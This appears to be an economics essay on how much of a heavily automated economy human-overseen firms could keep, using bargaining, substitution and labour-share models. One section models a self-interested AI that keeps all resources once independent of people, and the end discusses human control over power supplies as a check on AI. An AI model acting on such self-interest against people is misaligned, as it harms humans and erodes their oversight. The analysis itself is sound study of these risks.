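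In the Bund pit, people had to handle every trade in a simple contract that customers could buy more cheaply elsewhere. In New York, software handles most trades without waiting for anyone, and people step in at a few important moments. A human-overseen supplier could do the same by letting software accept routine orders within limits set by managers, who would review unusual orders in a daily batch. This would not help if the supplier's important decisions were also urgent.

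### When AI needs nothing from people

Faster approval will not keep a trading relationship going if the automated side no longer gains from it. Mohseni models this problem by treating humanity and AI as two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources. If people receive a share *x* and cooperate, AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*), where *κ* is its capability. If AI keeps everything and works alone, it produces *κθ*, where *θ* measures its independence from people. An AI that cares only about its own output will therefore accept a deal only if

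*x* < 1 − *θ*

A very powerful AI would still give up resources for human help as long as it depended on that help, because greater capability multiplies its output with and without people by the same factor. If it would lose 30% of its output without people, it would give them up to 30% of the resources, and if it would lose nothing (*θ* = 1), it would give them nothing.

Well before that point, people can already be worse off than they were without AI. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, people need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before. With a fivefold improvement, they need 20%, so no deal can satisfy both sides if AI would lose less than 20% of its output without them. With a twentyfold improvement, the limit is 5%. Mohseni uses this result to answer the argument from comparative advantage, which shows that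 people add something but not that they add as much as they need to receive.

Competition affects who gets the gains from trade. Several AIs bidding for human help can raise the human share to at most 1 − *θ*. If several identical groups of people offer the same help, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A hundred human-overseen firms that sell the same repair service could therefore earn very little from it, even if automated factories could not run without repairs. To earn more, the firms would have to bargain jointly, which competition law often forbids, or offer something the factories could not get elsewhere.

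In Mohseni's model, the value of human cooperation falls to zero almost by definition, since full independence means that people add nothing. The result therefore depends on whether AI will become fully independent, and Mohseni assumes that its independence grows with its capability. He accepts that this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. Full independence would also require robots that can maintain the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories.

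The result also assumes that AI does not care about people and that people cannot hurt it. Even a fully independent AI would have reason to leave people a decent share if they could destroy enough of its output when talks failed. Mohseni expects this threat to weaken as AI becomes able to produce more.

The model applies only loosely to firms because it leaves out property. A human-overseen company that owns a copper mine can sell copper to automated manufacturers even if its managers add nothing, as long as courts protect its ownership. Mohseni replies that this protection is only as reliable as its enforcer, which might one day be another AI.

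Many automated firms would also have human owners. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it become the other party in Mohseni's model, and everyone else depends on how much those people need or care about them. Some of those owners might tell their firms to keep buying from human-overseen suppliers, though this would reduce their own profits.

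## How much of the economy could human-overseen firms keep?

Even if automated manufacturers stopped buying from human-overseen suppliers, households might keep buying from human-overseen clinics, restaurants and theatres. Their spending there would depend on how much more these businesses charged than automated ones, how readily households switched to the cheaper option, and how much they preferred the human-overseen one.

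### One price gap, opposite outcomes

Economists often combine these three things in one formula. The relative price, *p*, is the price of the human-overseen version divided by the price of the automated one. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how readily buyers switch: when *p* rises by 1%, the amount they buy of the human version relative to the automated one falls by about *σ*%. The strength of preference, *b*, is what they would spend on the human version for each dollar they spent on the automated one if both cost the same.

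For each automated unit, people then buy *b* × *p*^(−*σ*) human-overseen units. Each of those costs *p* times as much, so the human-overseen share of spending is

*b* × *p*^(1−*σ*) / (1 + *b* × *p*^(1−*σ*))

With *b* = 1, the shares are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Price ratio 1.1 | Price ratio 2 | Price ratio 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 11% | 0.1% |

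If human-overseen firms charge ten times as much as automated ones, they can take three-quarters of spending or almost none, depending on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is 4, people buy only one human-overseen unit for every 10,000 automated ones, so they spend a thousandth as much on the human-overseen version. If *σ* is 0.5, they buy about one for every three and spend about three times as much on the human-overseen version. At an elasticity of 1, the lower quantity exactly offsets the higher price, and people spend the same amount on each.

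A strong preference for human-overseen firms can make up for their higher prices, but it has to be much stronger where buyers switch easily. With an elasticity of 4, human-overseen firms need a *b* of 8 to keep half of all spending if their products cost twice as much as the automated version, and a *b* of 1,000 if they cost ten times as much.

The elasticity depends on what buyers are choosing between. A client who wants a correct tax return will readily switch bookkeepers, whereas cheap televisions are a poor replacement for childcare. The same firm can face both kinds of choice. Suppose people choose between human-served and machine-served products with an elasticity of 0.5, and human service costs ten times as much. Human service then gets 76% of spending. But customers also choose between cafés with a human manager and cafés where an AI manages the baristas. If the human-managed cafés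 cost 1.08 times as much, as in the earlier café example, and the elasticity is 10, they get a third of that 76%, or about 25% of the total. With an elasticity of 20, they get about 14%.

Imas told Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that economists have no data on the true elasticities. He would like to ask people what they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and what they would pay for the same service if a person did one of the tasks. The real-money experiments with games and stories are the closest to this comparison, and they found that people were willing to pay little extra for human work.

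### Why people might spend more on human work

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s how a part of the economy can take a growing share of spending because its productivity does not improve. His best-known example was a string quartet, which takes as many players and as many minutes to perform now as when it was written. Suppose that people buy ten shirts and ten haircuts, that each takes an hour of work, and that barbers always earn the same wages as shirtmakers. Haircuts then make up half of spending. If machines let a worker make ten shirts an hour, the shirts take one hour in total and the haircuts still take ten. Haircuts now make up 91% of spending, even though people buy the same number as before.

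This effect is called *Baumol's cost disease*, and Imas thinks it is good for workers. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2% are now, because machines made food cheap and people spent the savings on other things. He expects spending to shift similarly from automated goods to services that people value because a person provides them.

Cheaper goods also make people richer, and richer people want different things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (*Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, 2020) tried to separate this income effect from Baumol's price effect. They used household surveys from the United States and India and postwar data from 39 countries to explain how employment moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services. Income effects accounted for over 73% of the movement their model predicted within countries. Imas puts the figure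 at over 75%.

Comin and colleagues found that income effects were about as strong among richer households and countries as among poorer ones, whereas many earlier models assumed that these effects fade as people get rich. The finding gives some support to projecting income effects into a much richer future, though advanced AI might make countries far richer than any in the data.

In the spending formula, this kind of income effect means that *b* grows with income. Suppose that the elasticity is 4 and that *b* doubles from 1 to 2 when incomes rise tenfold. The human-overseen share then rises from 11% to 20% if the price ratio is 2, but only from 0.1% to 0.2% if the ratio is 10. Rising incomes therefore help human-overseen firms much more if their prices stay close to their rivals' prices.

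Services also include much that few customers want a person to handle, such as banking, software and telephone calls. The growth of services in the twentieth century shows that richer people wanted more education and medicine. But only people could teach and nurse then, so we can't infer from that growth how many would have paid extra for a human teacher if a machine had been as good.

Imas reports that in 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and that the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also argues that people never get enough of some of these things, because part of the pleasure is having what others can't. By his count, the fields in his relational sector already employ nearly 50 million Americans, or roughly three workers in ten.

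He accepts that wages may shrink as a share of national income, and predicts only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy. He is less hopeful about poorer countries that depend on making goods for rich ones. The figure of 50 million jobs measures employment rather than human control of firms, since an AI could manage the people who hold those jobs.

### Why new products could shrink the human share

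The economist Philip Trammell accepts that human work could come to dominate spending, but he does not expect it to. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he begins with an example that favours this outcome. Suppose people get 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) units of satisfaction from *K* units of machine-made goods, and 1 − e^(−*L*) from *L* units of human work. Machine-made goods can then provide up to ten units of satisfaction, while human work can provide only up to one.

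Human work can still receive nearly all spending, because machines multiply while the number of people stays the same. The price of a good depends on how much people value one more unit of it. If *L* stays at 1, human work gets 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that they place almost no value on another, but they still value human work, such as another concert, as much as before.

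This result holds only if machines keep making the same things. Trammell therefore lets the ceiling on satisfaction, *N*, rise as inventors come up with new products, so that people get *N* × (1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) from machine-made goods. If *N* grows in step with *K* and equals it, human work's share is

1 / (1 + *K*)

In this version, human work gets 9% of spending when *K* is 10 and 1% when *K* is 100. The first version gave it 99% when *K* was 10. So human work's share depends heavily on whether AI mostly makes existing products cheaper or mostly invents new ones.

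Trammell expects, based on history, that new products will keep attracting spending. The share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, though an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have expected people to spend nearly everything on singers once they had enough horses, cheese and yurts. People bought cars and smartphones instead. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as other companies invented new sodas. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and its wages make up less than 0.6% of GDP.

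Imas could fairly reply that singers are a small part of his relational sector. Teachers, nurses and hairdressers have kept a much larger share of the economy than singers have. Trammell attributes this to the lack of machines that could do their work. That is plausible, but it means there is no historical evidence of what happens once such machines exist. He also grants that human football might stay more popular than anything inventors come up with.

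Patel points out that computing's share of spending has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. But he adds that renting an H100, a popular AI chip, cost more in 2026 than it had three years earlier, because better AI had made computing more useful. If better AI keeps creating valuable uses for computing, spending on machines need not fall as they multiply.

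Human services also take up the customer's time, which doesn't grow with income. Someone who values an hour at a concert at $50 and an hour of machine-made entertainment at $80 will skip the concert even if it is free. As the machine-made alternative improves, *b* falls even if people like musicians as much as before. This argument is strongest for entertainment and weaker for a nurse who looks after a patient in bed or a cook who saves a busy family an hour.

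### When labour's share falls to zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. He distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy cannot keep growing without more *bottleneck work*, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and doing research. It can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of *supplementary work*, which might include hospitality, design and the arts.

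In his model, machines end up doing all of the bottleneck work, with or without people alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay with people for ever, simply because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. But no worker can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computing. If *H* is the computing power needed to replace everyone and *Q* is the computing power that exists, wages cannot exceed this share of national income:

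*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

If *H* is 100, the limit is 50% when *Q* is 100, 10% when *Q* is 900 and 1% when *Q* is 9,900. Total wages do not fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always leave and produce what they produced before. That argument fails if automated firms can outbid them for scarce land or energy they need, although Restrepo thinks AI would also expand the supply of both.

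He treats the human touch as extra computing. Someone who prefers a human therapist might change their mind if offered a tireless AI that matched the world's best therapists and devoted all its powers to that client. The limit holds unless some customers would refuse an AI no matter how good extra computing made it.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give sport as an example of such a refusal. Spectators want to see people struggle, and no amount of computing provides that. Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo's equations leave out the shift in demand that Comin and colleagues measured, and they expect automation to take longer than the mathematics suggests. They cite an estimate that, in jobs computer vision could already do, employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

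*Machines may also remain unable to do some essential work.* *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds to Restrepo's model one physical task that machines can never do. In the simplest version, workers keep a fixed share of income no matter how much computing power there is. This is the case where the elasticity in the spending formula is 1, so the share does not depend on the price.

These models concern wages, and people could earn wages even under an AI manager. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more relevant to oversight. It argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having people verify AI's work, because unchecked work can look useful while damaging the economy. People would then keep the jobs of setting goals, checking results and taking responsibility for them. If that is right, oversight could remain profitable in every industry, including steel and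 software. But this would require that people stay better than AI at checking, or that nobody trusts an AI to check. Cheap automated checks can already replace some human review.

### Where the customers' money comes from

Customers who prefer human service can buy it only if they have an income. Patel describes an economy in which people sell services to one another and buy goods from automated firms, while the machines don't buy human services such as a barista's coffee. Each purchase of goods moves money from people to the automated firms, and it returns only if those firms pay it out, for example through dividends or taxes.

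Suppose that automated firms pay people $100 billion a year, and that everyone spends 40% of their income on human services and the rest on automated goods. The first round of spending gives the people who provide those services $40 billion. They spend $16 billion of it on one another, and so on, which adds up to

$100 billion × 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ $67 billion

If the automated firms then grow tenfold but their owners reinvest all of the extra profit, people still receive $100 billion and human services still take in $67 billion. The share of the economy that goes to human services falls by about nine-tenths, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

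Who gets the money also matters. A million households with $100,000 each will buy far more haircuts and piano lessons than ten people with $10 billion each, who may invest most of it. *The AI Layoff Trap* shows that competing firms have little reason to protect their customers' incomes. Governments could tax automated firms and divide the revenue among everyone, but Imas worries that people who live on such payments would depend on whoever is in power. He thinks giving everyone shares in companies is one way to reduce that risk, as long as somebody can work out which companies to include.

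### How big existing niches are

Products that compete on something other than price give a rough idea of how large a protected niche can get. Organic food, which buyers often think is better for them, made up 6.1% of American food spending in 2025, or $70.1 billion, according to Natural Newsdesk's *US organic sales grew at double the rate of non-organic* (2026). Organic textiles, cosmetics, supplements and pet food together had just under 1% of their markets. Fresh produce made up almost 30% of organic sales, according to NCAT's *Organic Market Report Shows Strong Growth* (2026).

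Organic food is still gaining market share. Its sales rose by 6.9% in 2025, while the whole food market grew by 2.3%. At those rates, it would reach 10% of the market in about eleven years. The United States is already the world's largest organic market, with about two-fifths of global sales in 2024, based on figures in FiBL's *Global organic market hits all time high in 2024* (2026). A label for human-managed firms would probably do worse, since shoppers would not expect it to make their food healthier.

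Mechanical watches did much better by becoming luxuries. Electronic quartz watches keep better time and cost far less. After they arrived, employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s. Mechanical models now make up more than four-fifths of the value of Swiss watch exports, but a minority of the watches sold. Swiss watches are also a small share of the watches people wear. The research firm Strategy Analytics estimated that Apple alone sold about 31 million watches in 2019, compared with 21 million for the entire Swiss industry.

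| Niche | Recent size | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organic food | 6.1% of US food spending | A premium for how farmers produce food |
| Mechanical watches | Over 80% of the value of Swiss watch exports | A premium for an older technology |
| Handmade goods on Etsy | Under 1% of US online shopping | A premium for human work |
| Licensed occupations | Just over a fifth of US workers | Jobs that law reserves for qualified people |
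| Government | About 11% of US GDP | Services outside ordinary competition |

The figure for handmade goods is an upper limit for Etsy, the largest online marketplace for them. Shoppers bought about $10.9 billion of goods on its main site in 2024, while Americans spent about $1.2 trillion online. Etsy's total includes sales to foreign customers, second-hand goods and designs that machines print to order. It excludes sales at craft fairs and furniture workshops, so the whole market for handmade goods could be larger.

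The two biggest niches in the table depend on law and taxes, not on shoppers' choices. But a nurse's licence protects the nurse rather than the firm that employs the nurse, and a government agency is not a firm, so neither figure measures how many human-overseen firms could survive.

### A rough range

National accounts make it possible to turn this into a crude estimate. The figures below are approximate recent shares of American GDP, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's accounts by industry. Government makes up about 11%, which leaves 89% for the private economy. That part divides into three groups:

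* *Legally protected:* health care, private education and legal services, about 10% of GDP.
* *Provenance-valued:* hotels, restaurants, arts, recreation, hairdressing and similar personal services, about 6%.
* *Unprotected:* everything else, about 73%, including manufacturing, shops, finance, software, construction and property.

The estimate assumes that fully automated firms can do everything a human-overseen firm can, that markets have had time to settle, that the three groups stay the same size, and that patient owners make no difference. Neither an AI-managed hospital full of nurses nor a company with a frontman as its director counts as human-overseen.

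For the unprotected group, the spending formula gives the surviving share. Buyers there seldom care who runs a company, so the estimate uses an elasticity of 10 and a *b* of 1. Human-overseen firms then keep 16% of the market in the high case, where their prices are 1.2 times their rivals', 2.5% in the middle case, where they are 1.5 times as high, and 0.2% in the low case, where they are twice as high.

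For the other two groups, the estimate multiplies two guesses. The first is the share of the group's business that stays with firms that employ people to do the work customers see. In the middle case, this is three-quarters where the law requires such people and half where only customers want them. The second is the share of those firms that have humans in control, which is 10% in the low case, one in three in the middle case, in line with the café calculation, and 60% in the high case.

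| Group | Share of GDP | Human-overseen: low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legally protected | 10% | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Provenance-valued | 6% | 3% | 17% | 54% |
| Unprotected | 73% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 16% |
| All private firms | 89% | 1% | 6% | 24% |

Human-overseen firms would therefore keep between 1% and 24% of private output, with 6% in the middle case. If people also kept real control of 40%, 70% or 95% of government in the low, middle and high cases, the human-overseen share of the whole economy would be about 5%, 13% or 31%. The unprotected group includes the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves. No firm is involved in this rent, but removing it barely changes the result.

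The least certain number is the elasticity for unprotected firms, which measures how readily customers switch. If it were 4 instead of 10, human-overseen firms with prices 1.5 times as high would keep 23% of that group instead of 2.5%, and the middle estimate for all private firms would rise from 6% to about 23%. Measuring this elasticity better would improve the estimate more than anything else.

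The growth that Imas predicts makes less difference. If the provenance-valued group tripled to 18% of GDP at the expense of the unprotected one, the middle estimate would rise only to 8%, because most of the new cafés and theatres would have AI managers. If humans controlled two in three staffed firms instead of one in three, the estimate would rise to 10% even without growth in any sector.

Repealing the laws would cut the estimate to about 3.5%, if the protected industries then behaved like unprotected ones. Trammell told Patel that he considers licensing "transitional", because he thinks a political system run by AI would eventually outcompete the alternatives. The mandate for flight engineers lasted only 17 years, though doctors' licences have lasted much longer.

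### Large spending, little control

Even a large share of spending could leave people in control of very little. The spending formula multiplies quantities by prices, so a sector can take more of people's money just by becoming relatively expensive. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a *b* of 1, the two shares move in opposite directions:

| Price ratio | Human-overseen share of spending | Human-overseen share of units produced |
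| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |

If each unit takes the same energy to produce, whoever makes it, human-overseen firms end up with 91% of spending but use only 9% of the energy. The real difference could be larger, since a massage or a piano lesson takes much less energy than a tonne of steel.

Spending can be a poor measure of physical resources, as farming shows. American farms produce about 1% of the country's GDP on roughly two-fifths of its land. Food is cheap because machines and fertiliser made it plentiful, but the country would starve without it. A person who controlled every farm would have far more power than one would expect from farming's share of GDP.

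Consumer spending also leaves out investment. Suppose the owners of automated firms receive $100 billion in one year, reinvest half in factories and data centres, and spend the other half, including $25 billion on human services. Later they receive $1,000 billion a year, reinvest $900 billion and spend $100 billion, including $80 billion on human services. Human services have risen from 50% to 80% of their consumption, but fallen from 25% to 8% of everything they buy.

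Patel sees this pattern among the rich already. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth is in Meta shares. Meta, which he controls, spends its profits on data centres instead of paying them out for him to consume. Trammell adds that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most, so in the long run they could own most of it. Their tastes would then shape what the economy builds, even if everyone else spent heavily on human company. He thinks the rich may also come to compete for status through what they own, such as a rocket company, and less through what they consume.

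Restrepo's distinction suggests that human-overseen firms would survive mostly in supplementary work, such as restaurants and live music, while automated firms produced the food and energy. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the future he describes, nobody would miss us. For example, a strike by every human-overseen restaurant would inconvenience customers but would not shut down the power stations.

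A small amount of spending in the right place could do much more to keep people in control. Utilities make up only about 1.5% of American GDP and are already heavily regulated. If people kept real authority over the electricity supply, they could switch off a data centre or refuse to connect a new one. Running cafés would not give them that power, however many they ran.
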